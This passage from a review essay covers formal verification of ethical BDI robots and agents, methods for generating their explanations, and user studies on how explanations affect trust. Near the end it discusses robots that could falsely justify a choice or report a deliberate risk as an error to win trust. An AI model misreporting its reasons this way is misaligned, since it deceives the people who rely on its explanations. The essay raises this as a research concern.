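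| The dangerous object | The safe object | Intercepts the human, then goes to the safe object |
| The dangerous object | The dangerous object, on the human's orders | Intercepts the human, then obeys |

In the third trial, the robot compared five destinations: the two objects and the three interception points. Only two of the interception points would keep the human far enough from danger. Both would bring the robot itself too close to the danger, so it chose the one that kept it farther away. Its simulator misjudged the walking times, and it reached the human from the side, but frequent replanning got it there in time.

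A fifth trial added a preference for arriving early and waiting. The robot then intercepted the human closer to the danger but directly on his path, which left room for timing errors.

These trials show that the layer can work on physical robots, but its success rate is unknown because Bremner and colleagues report only one run per experiment, which they describe as representative. Four cameras tracked everyone's position, and the robot correctly assumed that the human would walk in a straight line.

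For the proofs, AJPF supplied every possible result of comparing the tasks. The properties proved corresponded to Asimov's laws. The property for the second law, for example, was that if the robot selects a task that leaves it farther from where a human told it to go, the alternative must put the human in more danger.

| Number of tasks | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
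| Three | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. Even with three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the search after a week because it had not finished. It finished only after they assumed that the comparisons were consistent, so that if the first task is safer than the second and the second is safer than the third, then the first is safer than the third.

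Three tasks were considered sufficient for the model checking because the planner adds three, but the robot compared five in its rescue trial. A separate argument about the comparison rules might extend the result to five, although the model checker did not cover that case. The model checker also checked a translation of the decision rules, not the Python program that ran on the robot.

### Ethical rules that change with the context

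The NAO robot kept the same order of priorities throughout a trial, but some considerations matter more at certain times. For example, people usually want to see in the evening but don't need to while asleep. JUNO, which Dennis and colleagues built in 2021, puts the HERA ethical reasoner inside a BDI-style agent and adjusts HERA's model to the situation. A programmer describes each context with a formula that is true when the context applies and a list of changes to a default model. In each cycle, JUNO updates its beliefs, restores the default model and applies the changes for every context whose formula is true. HERA then determines which actions are permissible, and JUNO carries out one of them.

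In the smart home example, the default model assigns a value of 10 to being able to see and −1 to using electricity. On a dark evening, turning on the lights therefore scores 9. At night, the context changes the value of seeing to 0, so turning on the lights scores −1 and the house leaves them off. By day, people can already see, so turning on the lights would add only the −1 for using electricity.

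The house can also turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. If HERA uses utilitarian reasoning, the house does this whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. If HERA applies Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means, it permits turning on the console only when the parent is wrapping presents, because in the model the children benefit from the presents. Kant's principle forbids some actions but doesn't rank the permitted ones, so JUNO uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose among them.

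In JUNO, two contexts that could apply together must not give different values to the same thing. If waking people is bad in the night context, it cannot be good in a fire context unless the programmer rewrites the formulas so that the contexts never overlap. The programmer therefore has to resolve conflicts between contexts.

AJPF checked the house under every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. Dennis and colleagues proved the evacuation property, □(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)), for both the utilitarian and the Kantian versions.

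### Is the policy right?

The proof about evacuation supports one of three claims that we might want to make about an ethical agent:

| Claim | How it could be false | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows its policy | The care robot offers tablets after learning of the allergy | Model checking |
| The policy is right | A house keeps people inside during a fire to save electricity | Checking cases where people agree on the right answer |
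| The agent's picture of the world is accurate | A broken smoke detector reports no fire | Testing the sensors; monitoring the system in use |

The second row refers to the smart home whose program correctly applied the principle of double effect and so ruled out an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that an explicit policy needs further verification even after the people concerned have approved it. People who approve a policy can miss what it implies, as the house's own developers did.

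They recommend checking both that the program follows the ethical theory it is meant to implement, as in the proofs about Asimov's laws, and that it takes the action people want in particular scenarios. As an example of the second check, they gave an aircraft any combination of four landing sites and checked that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. This kind of check can expose a bad policy, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to write down. It also requires people to agree on the right action, which they don't for many trolley problems.

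People can make mistakes when they encode a sound policy. In another ETHAN scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or go straight on towards a crewed aircraft. According to the text, hitting the crewed aircraft is the worst violation, so ETHAN turns left. But the printed code reverses the ranks, making damage to ETHAN's own aircraft the worst. A program that used those ranks would go straight on, and it would still pass a check that it follows its encoded policy.

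The same risk applies to the properties. In the published work on the NAO robots, the formulas for the first and third laws do not match their explanations in words. Read literally, the formula for the first law requires that the chosen task never be safer for the human than the alternative. This is probably a misprint, because the intended program would not satisfy it.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, suggest translating formal properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them. The translation should come from the formula itself, because a reader who saw only the correct explanation of the first law would not notice the mistake in the formula.

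### Is the agent's picture of the world accurate?

A model checker can try every combination of beliefs, but it doesn't check whether any of them is true. If ETHAN's planner fails to detect people in a field, it labels the field as harmless, and the aircraft can land there without violating any verified property. Luckcuck and colleagues would limit machine learning to narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images and leave the major decisions to a BDI agent. Those decisions can then be model checked, but the agent still acts on whatever the image recogniser outputs.

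Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger only because its beliefs were not accurate enough. They compare it to a person who considers all the information she has and competently makes the safest choice she can. This comparison is too generous to an agent that gathers little information. A care robot that never looked up allergies would never *knowingly* give anyone the wrong tablets, so it would pass the check, even though a nurse who did the same would be negligent. A developer could rule this out by also proving that the robot always consults the patient's record before it offers any medicine, although the record could still be wrong.

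Software that monitors the agent in use can catch some of these problems. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor, which can react if the real environment breaks one of them. For example, the monitor could detect that the robot's comparisons had become inconsistent, but not that a person had an allergy nobody had recorded.

If an agent learns its users' values, its policy changes and an earlier proof may no longer apply. As a direction for research, Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, check them again against standard scenarios, and raise an alert if a user's preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. Checking the NAO robot's three tasks took about three days for each property, so the check would have to be much faster for a smart home to repeat it whenever its residents'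 preferences changed.

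## How does a BDI agent explain its actions?

A proof can assure a developer that a smart home will follow its policy, but a resident who finds the lights off will want to know why the system left them off tonight. BDI programs seem well suited to explaining this because they choose actions using beliefs, goals and plans that a person can read. The hard part is deciding which beliefs and goals to include in the explanation and making sure that they actually produced the choice.

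### How people explain what they do

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain intentional actions with three kinds of reasons. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues base their method on this finding. A woman who bought a book on her way home might mention a desire ("I wanted to read it today"), a belief ("the shop had a copy") or a valuing ("I enjoy that shop"). Malle treats valuings, which the commuter program used to compare ways of travelling, as a separate kind of reason. A person can appreciate snow, for example, without trying to bring it about.

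A BDI program already stores beliefs and goals, and experiments have found that people use the same concepts to explain what robots do. But a standard program has no valuings, so Winikoff and colleagues add preferences between plans. They label each plan with its effects, as the design for the meal-choosing robot does.

Familiar words make an explanation easier to read, but they can also mislead. When a person says she preferred one option to another, we assume she compared the two. A program's "preference" may only mean that one plan came before another in a file.

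### Collecting an agent's reasons

The algorithm that Winikoff and colleagues published in 2021 needs a goal-plan tree and a record of the agent's actions. Their example is an agent that wants coffee at a university:

- Goal: get coffee
  - *either* kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available: get a card, go to the kitchen, get the coffee
    - Subgoal: get a card
      - *either* fetch its own card, if it has one
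      - *or* borrow a colleague's, if a colleague is available
  - *or* office coffee, if Ann is in her office: go there, take a pod, make the coffee
  - *or* shop coffee, if it has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but bad, the office coffee is free and good, and the shop coffee is very good but expensive. If somebody asks why the agent did something it never did, the only answer is that it didn't. Otherwise, the algorithm collects four things:

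1. The goals that the action served. It leaves out a goal that merely offers alternatives, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. The conditions that held, both for the action and its earlier steps and for the options that led to it. It leaves out conditions that an earlier step necessarily brought about, such as being at the shop after going there.
3. The options ruled out, because their conditions did not hold.
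4. The options that were available but less preferred.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes a case where the agent has its own card and some money, a colleague could lend it a card, and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. When someone asks why it fetched its own card, the answer has six factors. D marks a desire, B a belief and V a valuing, and *x* < *y* means the agent preferred *y* to *x*.

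| Factor | In words | Why the algorithm includes it |
|---|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | It wanted kitchen coffee | Goal served |
| B: ownCard | It had its own card | Condition that held |
| B: staffCardAvailable | A staff card was available | Condition that held |
| B: ¬AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office | Option ruled out |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Option less preferred |
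| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Option less preferred |

The two valuings are the weakest part of the answer. The algorithm infers a preference from the fact that the agent went to the kitchen when it could have gone to the shop. This inference is sound only if the program chose by preference. Winikoff therefore lets the developer mark some choices in the tree as ordered, where the program takes the first option whose condition holds, as Jason does by default. For those choices, the algorithm lists the conditions that ruled out earlier options and reports no preference. If the developer marks an ordered choice as a free one, the explanation will contain a preference that the agent never had.

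In the 2021 version, an agent can also explain an action by saying what it was preparing to do or what it had already tried without success. It can say that it went to the kitchen because it needed to be there to get coffee, or that it went to the shop because it had already tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's office. After a bed blocked the corridor, the care robot could explain that it paged Kim only because its own attempt to reach Mr Hale had failed.

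A further algorithm turns the factors into English, but it can leave out important ones. In one example, the agent starts near the shop and cares equally about quality and price. The generated sentence gives better quality and shorter distance as reasons for choosing the shop, but omits that it costs more than the other two options. In another example, the explanation is that the agent chooses the kitchen despite its poorer coffee because it is cheaper and closer. A moral explanation should include drawbacks, as the second example does, because the people affected need to know what harm the agent accepted as well as what good it expected.

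### Why this instead of that?

Six factors make a long answer to a question about a staff card. People who ask why an agent did something often want to know why it didn't do a particular alternative, called the foil. Winikoff's 2026 method uses the foil to shorten the list of factors.

It drops goals and conditions that lie above both the action and the foil in the tree, since these would have applied either way. It also drops options that were ruled out or less preferred at choices made before the action and the foil separated. Finally, it ignores the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that people ask about the first thing that surprised them, which is risky when the real mistake was an earlier step that the user didn't notice.

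If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred using it to borrowing one. The explanation omits the goal of getting kitchen coffee and the availability of a staff card, because either card would have served that goal. It also omits Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop, because they belong to an earlier choice.

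How much the explanation shrinks depends on the foil. If we apply the same rules by hand to "why did you fetch your own card instead of going to the shop?", all six factors remain, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing between the kitchen and the shop. When the user gives no foil, the method combines the answers for every possible foil, so it would return all six here as well.

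Winikoff tested how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are than full ones by generating 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes, with up to five levels and five branches per goal. For every action in each tree, he generated a run that included it and compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each possible foil. The median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant once the full one had more than about ten factors. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

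A contrastive explanation can't be longer than the full one, because the method only removes factors. In the test, the method shortened larger explanations more, but the test didn't measure whether the remaining factors are the ones a person needs. Winikoff examined that separately with human participants.

### Comparing records until they differ

Sometimes the user cannot supply a useful foil because she doesn't know where her picture of the events went wrong. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) treats explanation as a search for the point where the agent's record of its beliefs, plans and actions differs from the user's idea of what should have happened.

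In their first example, a robot has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a site and drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the user asks why it didn't move on at time 17. The robot asks why she thought it should. She gives the plan she expected, which requires the robot to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of reaching the site, and to believe that the terrain is safe. They go through these conditions one at a time and find that both records have the robot at the waypoint with that goal. In her record, however, the terrain had been safe since time 6, while in the robot's it became unsafe at time 15. She asks why, and the robot reports that it perceived the change at that moment. The dialogue ends there because perceptions come from outside the program, which has no further explanation for them.

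Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each answer either settles a point or moves the discussion to an earlier time. They also prove that when the two records differ on an action, some dialogue will lead to the source of the difference, which may be a plan that only one side has, a different order of priority between plans, or a different perception.

The bound they give for the number of moves is O(g^(Tk)), where *g* is the number of conditions in a plan, *T* the number of time steps and *k* the number of plans. This grows exponentially with the number of plans, although they describe the complexity as polynomial in the size of the plan library and the plans' conditions. The bound is a worst case, and the terrain dialogue took only twelve moves, but the proof does not guarantee that dialogues about a large program will stay short.

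The method assumes that both participants correctly work out what their own plans and beliefs imply. A real user may forget a condition or apply a plan wrongly, and Dennis and Oren leave handling such mistakes to future work. In their implementation, a second program takes the human's role.

The other example bears more directly on ethics. A robot is at a site such as a nuclear waste store, where both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection. It inspects the barrels, and the user asks why it didn't inspect the walls. The user and the robot find that they agree about the facts but give the two plans different priorities, and the dialogue ends. The user now knows exactly where they disagree, but she can't ask why the barrels should come first because the dialogue has no move for that question.

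### Does the explanation come from the run itself?

The last of the four tests for explicit ethical deliberation is whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it cites what actually produced the choice. A goal-plan tree describes everything a program could do, so an explanation based on it can be hard to match to a particular run. For example, if a robot checks the same corridor five times, the tree doesn't distinguish the third check from the fourth. Two systems from 2026 address this by basing explanations on detailed records of what happened.

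In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues extend the earlier method by attaching a time to every factor. The record contains the agent's beliefs, actions and adopted plans, with the plans' variables replaced by specific values. A separate program written in the logic language Prolog derives the explanation from this record. Agents can also ask one another for explanations with a message called AskWhy.

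One demonstration of the system uses a cleaning robot that moves from place to place until it finds rubbish. The system is asked why the robot picked something up at time 2, and the printed excerpt of its answer lists eight factors. At time 2 the robot believed there was rubbish, and at time 1 it had believed there was none. It also had five goals with names such as "ensure_pick_rec", and the condition for moving on did not hold. A programmer could use this answer, but most people would need a shorter one.

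The answer correctly mentions no preference. The robot had no choice to make, because the plan for moving on applies only when there is no rubbish. Earlier in the same paper, an imagined cleaning robot explains that it preferred taking the rubbish to the bin over exploring further. That explanation would have been easy to understand, but it would have been false for the robot in the demonstration.

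AgentSpeaX is unfinished. Its developers have built software that records Jason runs, but they translated the robot's record into Prolog by hand. AgentSpeaX leaves out unstated preconditions, so its answers can be incomplete. It also only partly covers plans triggered by a change of belief. The care robot would need such a plan to stop a delivery when it learned of Mr Hale's allergy, so AgentSpeaX might not fully explain one of the robot's most important decisions.

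Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer only contrastive questions, and they look for the event that made the foil impossible. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner wants to know why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

1. It searches the log for the plan that produced the order.
2. It searches the plan library for a plan that includes getting a beer. If it finds several, it takes the one whose conditions are most like those of the real plan.
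3. It lists the conditions that the foil plan has and the real plan lacks, written Δ = Pre(foil) \ Pre(real).
4. For each condition in Δ, it searches backwards through the log for the last event that made the condition false.

The search ends at the moment the robot reached the fridge and dropped its belief that beer was available. Winikoff's method would report only that no beer was available, whereas Ex-Plan also reports when the robot found this out.

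Davies and Esfandiari list the availability of beer as the only condition in Δ. Under their printed rule, Δ should also include the condition that the robot isn't already holding a beer, which the foil plan has and the real plan lacks. The omission doesn't change the answer, because that condition was true and the last step finds no event that made it false.

A faithful answer can still be unhelpful. In another trial, a self-driving car turns left instead of taking its usual right turn. Ex-Plan explains that the car dropped its belief that right was the chosen route, which is hardly more informative than the turn itself. The passenger would want to know about the traffic report that made the car drop that belief. Ex-Plan can trace such links backwards, but only if the log records them.

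| | AgentSpeaX | Ex-Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it works from | Timed record of beliefs, adopted plans and actions | Event log and plan library |
| What it returns | Goals, beliefs and preferences, each with a time | The event that blocked the foil |
| Where the alternatives come from | Other plans for the same event | The plan that best matches the user's foil |
| If both options were available | Reports a preference, provided the record includes one | Often cannot explain the choice |
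| How its developers tried it | One Jason program, with the record translated by hand | Three small programs, on a platform that produces suitable logs |

Ex-Plan and AgentSpeaX both take the agent's actual choice from the record, but Ex-Plan has to guess which alternative plan the user had in mind, and that plan may never have been an option at the time. AgentSpeaX comes closer to describing the decision as the program made it, while Ex-Plan has been shown to produce answers from logs without manual translation.

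The last two rows matter most for ethical agents. Ex-Plan works best when a condition blocked the alternative, as when an allergy rules out a medicine. In most moral conflicts, the agent could have taken either action, and people want to know why it chose the one it did.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

An agent explains a choice by identifying the reasons that produced it. Terror Bomber could accurately explain his raid by citing his desire to end the war and his belief that killing the children would end it, but to justify the raid he would have to show that these reasons were good enough.

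The care robot can illustrate the same difference. Suppose that Mr Hale is in pain at midnight. The robot can drive to him, page Kim, or leave the tablets until morning if the doctor has marked the dose as able to wait. The corridor is clear, Kim is on duty, and the doctor has not marked the dose. The robot pages Kim. No system produced the following explanation, but it contains the factors that the 2021 method would collect, with the cost of the choice added:

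> I paged Kim because I wanted a nurse to take Mr Hale his tablets. She was on duty, and nobody had marked the dose as able to wait. I could have driven to him myself, which would have been faster, but I preferred to page Kim because that disturbs the fewest patients, which is the most important attribute.

Now suppose the programmer had ranked battery use first and the patients' sleep last. The robot would still page Kim, since that saves it a drive, and its explanation would be the same except for the final reason, which would be "because it uses the least battery". Both explanations would be faithful, but only the original one gives a reason that could justify making a man in pain wait longer. A faithful explanation is valuable even when it doesn't justify the action, because it lets people discover that an agent did something acceptable for a bad reason. The same agent might leave Mr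 Hale without his tablets on another night if that saved battery.

If Mr Hale asks why other patients' sleep should matter more than the speed of his pain relief, the robot can only repeat its ranking. In AgentSpeaX, a preference may come from a priority that the designer set, or simply from the order in which a programmer wrote the plans. In the second case, a complete and accurate explanation can end with that order.

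People's justifications also have to end somewhere. A nurse may justify protecting the other patients' sleep by saying that it helps them recover, and if we keep asking why, she will eventually have nothing to add. But she can listen to Mr Hale, realise that his pain is worse than she thought, and change her mind about what matters most tonight. None of these explanation methods lets the robot revise its ranking in response to what he tells it.

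The hospital could at least record who set the ranking and why. The robot could then refer Mr Hale to people who can defend the ranking or change it. It should attribute the reasons for the ranking to them, because the program used only the ranking itself when it decided to page Kim.

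## Do the explanations help people understand and judge the agent?

Mr Hale can challenge the robot's ranking only if he realises from its explanation that a ranking decided his case. Researchers have run several experiments on how people respond to explanations from BDI agents. Most are small surveys, and they measure different things:

- Preference: which explanation people like best or consider most useful
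- Perceived understanding: whether people think they understand the agent
- Actual understanding: whether they can say correctly why the agent acted, or predict what it will do in a new situation
- Trust: whether they are willing to rely on the agent
- Warranted trust: whether they rely on it more when it deserves it and less when it doesn't

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. Mr Hale might like a short explanation, feel that he understands the robot and trust it with his medicine, but still wrongly expect the robot itself to come the next time he is in pain. If the robot's real priority is saving battery, his trust is also misplaced.

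### Goals or beliefs?

The early experiments were about training. A trainee practising firefighting with virtual colleagues, for example, needs to know why those colleagues act as they do. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues programmed virtual characters as BDI agents that could explain an action by citing a single goal or belief. They ran three studies to see which kind of explanation people found most useful.

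In the first study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played a 20-minute scenario about a fire on a ship. They explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words, as they would for trainees, and then picked the best of four generated explanations for each action. Of the 88 explanations in their own words, 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two. When they picked from the generated explanations, they chose one that gave a goal about three times out of four.

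In the second study, 20 participants who were unfamiliar with firefighting chose among four explanations for each of 16 actions by a leading firefighter at a house fire. They mostly preferred beliefs. They chose the belief that led to the action 85% of the time when the firefighter had picked one of several alternatives, and 97% of the time when the action depended on a condition.

The third study used a virtual cook and 30 people who knew how to make pancakes. Each person rated one kind of explanation for the cook's actions on a scale from 1 to 5. Goals scored higher than beliefs, but no kind of explanation averaged more than 3.4 for any type of action. When participants could pick reasons from the cook's whole goal tree, they picked 1.7 on average. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues concluded in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* that every action seemed to need at least one reason besides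 its immediate goal.

Harbers and her co-authors suggest that familiarity explains why the instructors and cooks favoured goals while the novices favoured beliefs. A novice can often guess what a firefighter is trying to do but not what the firefighter has noticed. This is plausible, although the studies also differed in their tasks, types of action and available explanations. If familiarity is the reason, programmers and nurses are poor judges of which explanations will help patients.

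A later survey suggests that what the listener already knows about the particular situation matters too. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, showed 33 people from academic institutions a picture of a kitchen robot and described surprising things it did. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. Participants rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness:

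| What the explanation contains | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Only the action | 1.53 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| The facts that mattered for the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |

Explanations that stated the robot's goal scored badly, even though most people know how kitchens work. In the dishwasher scenario, the user has just given the robot its goal, so she learns nothing from hearing it again. She needs to know that the robot can't open the dishwasher while it is holding cups.

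Participants were also more likely to want an explanation when an action surprised them, with each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplying the odds by 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a program for Jason that explains an action when the user would not expect it to follow the previous one, then treats that action as expected. That would avoid annoying people in a kitchen, but surprise is a poor guide to when an agent owes someone a moral explanation. A patient whom the robot visits last every night will eventually stop being surprised but may still deserve an explanation.

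### Do people want to hear the agent's preferences?

The experiments described so far compared goals, beliefs and actions, but none tested valuings. In their coffee study, Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly divided the participants into three groups, and each group read about an agent that got its coffee from a different place. Everyone then ranked five explanations:

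| Contents | Example, for coffee from Ann's office |
|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money" |
| Abstract valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available" |
| Concrete valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop" |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room" |
| Goal and belief | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" |

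Participants ranked the concrete valuing and the combination of valuing and beliefs above the other explanations. Two of the three groups preferred the combination to the concrete valuing alone. The abstract valuing came last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best. This suggests that people may be less satisfied when an ethical agent names a value, as in "I did it for safety", than when it says how the options compared.

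Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a different scenario. They recruited participants through lectures, email and social media, and asked them to imagine SAM, a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations were, then ranked them.

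The favourite combined beliefs with a valuing. It said that no bicycle was available, that there was money for a ticket, and that the bus was fastest, which SAM believed mattered most to the user. Next came the valuing alone and an explanation with every kind of reason. The two explanations without a valuing came last. The analysis estimated how each ingredient changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

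- A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11.
- Beliefs multiplied them by about 2.3.
- Desires multiplied them by about 1.7.
- A link between steps, such as needing a ticket in order to take the bus, cut them by more than two thirds.

Winikoff and Sidorenko don't recommend dropping links yet, because only the longest explanation had one and people may have disliked its length.

These surveys give consistent evidence that people like to hear valuings. One reason may be that the other explanations did not answer the question. A missing bicycle and enough money for a ticket do not explain why SAM didn't expect the user to walk. When several options are open, an explanation has to include the reason the agent preferred one, and moral conflicts usually involve several open options.

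But SAM's valuing was also easy to like, because it cited what SAM thought the user wanted. By contrast, when the care robot pages Kim at midnight, it tells Mr Hale that it put other patients' sleep ahead of faster relief for him. We can't use a survey about a bus ticket to predict how he will react to that.

### Full explanations, contrastive explanations and silence

In 2026, Winikoff compared explanations with no explanation. He recruited adults through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants, and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 more who gave inconsistent answers about trust. That left 104 people in three randomly assigned groups of about 35, which read full explanations, contrastive explanations, or no explanation.

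Every participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Software generated the reasons for the agents' actions from goal-plan trees, and a person put them into English. For instance, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand because it has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer. The full explanation adds that it wants to make pancake mix and wants to make pancakes.

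| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems | No significant difference for either kind |
| Perceived understanding | Higher in one scenario of six | Not measured |
| Belief that the system did what it should | Higher in two scenarios | Lower with full explanations in two other scenarios; no significant difference with contrastive ones |
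| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Preference, asked of all three groups | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, neither clearly in two | Not measured |

On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.33 and 3.5 without any explanation. The medians for full explanations are uncertain because one passage of the paper gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another reverses them. Either way, full explanations have the lowest median. Winikoff writes that they reduced trust compared with giving none, but the difference was not significant in his own test.

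The findings for single scenarios are also fragile. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *p*, the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect, is below 0.05. Testing six scenarios gives six chances of a false positive, so a standard correction lowers the threshold to about 0.008. The finding on perceived understanding (*p* = 0.041) would not be significant at that threshold, and neither would the two findings that full explanations lowered confidence in the system's correctness (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012).

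The wording of the explanations may account for some of the results. In one scenario, the drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is only that the drone wasn't at the station yet. This leaves out the low battery and explains why the drone didn't start charging at once, which few people would ask. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suspects a similar mismatch in another scenario, where the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and the explanation contrasts this with tossing it.

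In the last two drone scenarios, the drone's task is to deliver supplies, but the printed full explanations say that its task is to guide a rescue worker. The contrastive explanations don't contain this mistake. Participants rated their overall trust in the drone right after these scenarios, so the mistake could have contributed to the lower trust among people who read full explanations.

None of the explanations contained a valuing, so the only experiment here that compared trust with and without BDI explanations left out the element people liked best in the two earlier surveys. The experiment is better evidence about shortening a list of facts and goals than about explaining a choice between competing values.

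### What the surveys leave unmeasured

| Study | Preference or usefulness | Perceived understanding | Actual understanding | Trust | Warranted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training studies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Coffee | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bus ticket | Yes | Of the explanation, not the agent | No | Yes, but not for each explanation | No |
| Kitchen robot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
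| Pancakes and rescue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

People in the bus-ticket survey were asked whether they trusted SAM *because* it could give them a relevant explanation. Someone who trusted SAM for another reason would not know how to answer. The answers also correlated moderately with people's general trust in technology (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match, for 74 people). In the 2026 experiment, the corresponding correlations were 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. General attitudes to technology therefore influence trust in a particular agent, but the agent's behaviour and explanations could also matter.

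To test actual understanding, a researcher could ask participants what the agent would do in a situation they had not seen. To test whether their trust is warranted, the researcher would need to show them both sound and faulty agents. None of the five rows in the table includes either test. Higher trust counts as a success in the 2026 experiment because Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy. If the drone had been abandoning people who needed it, an explanation that lowered trust would have been a success.

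Research on other systems is another reason to keep the measures separate. Winikoff cites work by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. He also cites a study led by Frank Kaptein of a health-support program for children with diabetes, in which explanations made participants less likely to follow the program's recommendations. Whether that was a bad result depends on how good the recommendations were.

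### When people think the agent did wrong

Few people would call it wrong for a robot to mix batter by hand, though some may find it odd. The drone that leaves to recharge is closer to a moral case because it had agreed to guide somebody, but the scenario doesn't specify whether the delay endangers anyone. These surveys therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to an explanation when they object to the decision.

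Experiments on robots' moral decisions address this more directly. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that violate one norm to uphold another. Here a justification is an explanation that also names the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed with the robot's action. The proposed reason is that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

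Mr Hale might likewise still think that the robot should have come to him at once, yet trust it more after hearing that it was protecting other patients' sleep. This is encouraging for BDI agents that store norms and values separately, because they have the information they need to justify their actions. But the finding concerns how trustworthy a robot *seems*, so a robot that had paged Kim to save battery might gain as much trust by falsely claiming that it was protecting patients' sleep.

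Human-sounding reasons can also fail to convince. In earlier experiments on suspiciously generous offers, a robot offered people a cookie and $2, explaining that it had already eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch considered this implausible for a robot and repeated the experiment with plausibility in mind in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*. A designer could make a robot's reasons more plausible, but they could still be false.

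An agent that honestly explains a deliberate choice may even lose trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a virtual human or a robot on a simulated military mission. After they met a hazard, some of these partners explained that they had failed to detect it. Others said they had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored all three aspects of trustworthiness that the study measured (ability, benevolence and integrity), while explaining a choice restored trustworthiness only in part.

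That reaction is reasonable, since a partner who knowingly risked your safety for the mission may do it again. It also gives a developer who wants only to raise trust a reason to make robots report their choices as mistakes. A BDI agent that passed the faithfulness test could not do this, and might earn less trust than an agent that misreported its choices.

The military partner's explanation gave its priority, much as a justification does, yet it restored less trust than the explanation that the partner had failed to detect the hazard. The two lines of research are compatible, because one compared justifications with bare explanations and the other compared explaining the outcome as a choice with explaining it as an error. They may also differ in who bore the consequences of the decision. In the justification experiments, people judged a robot as observers, while in the mission the participants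 themselves were at simulated risk. Mr Hale is himself in pain, so his position is closer to that of the mission participants.

### Blame for the decision and blame for the explanation

People also judge the decision itself. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) wrote a version of the trolley problem in which an assistant advises a person on whether to switch a train onto a side track. Participants read about either a human or a robot assistant, rated how much blame it deserved from 0 to 10, and explained their answers. They judged both assistants more positively for advice that favoured the common good over an individual's life. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that people in Japan and the United States blamed robots more when the robots failed to intervene in moral dilemmas.

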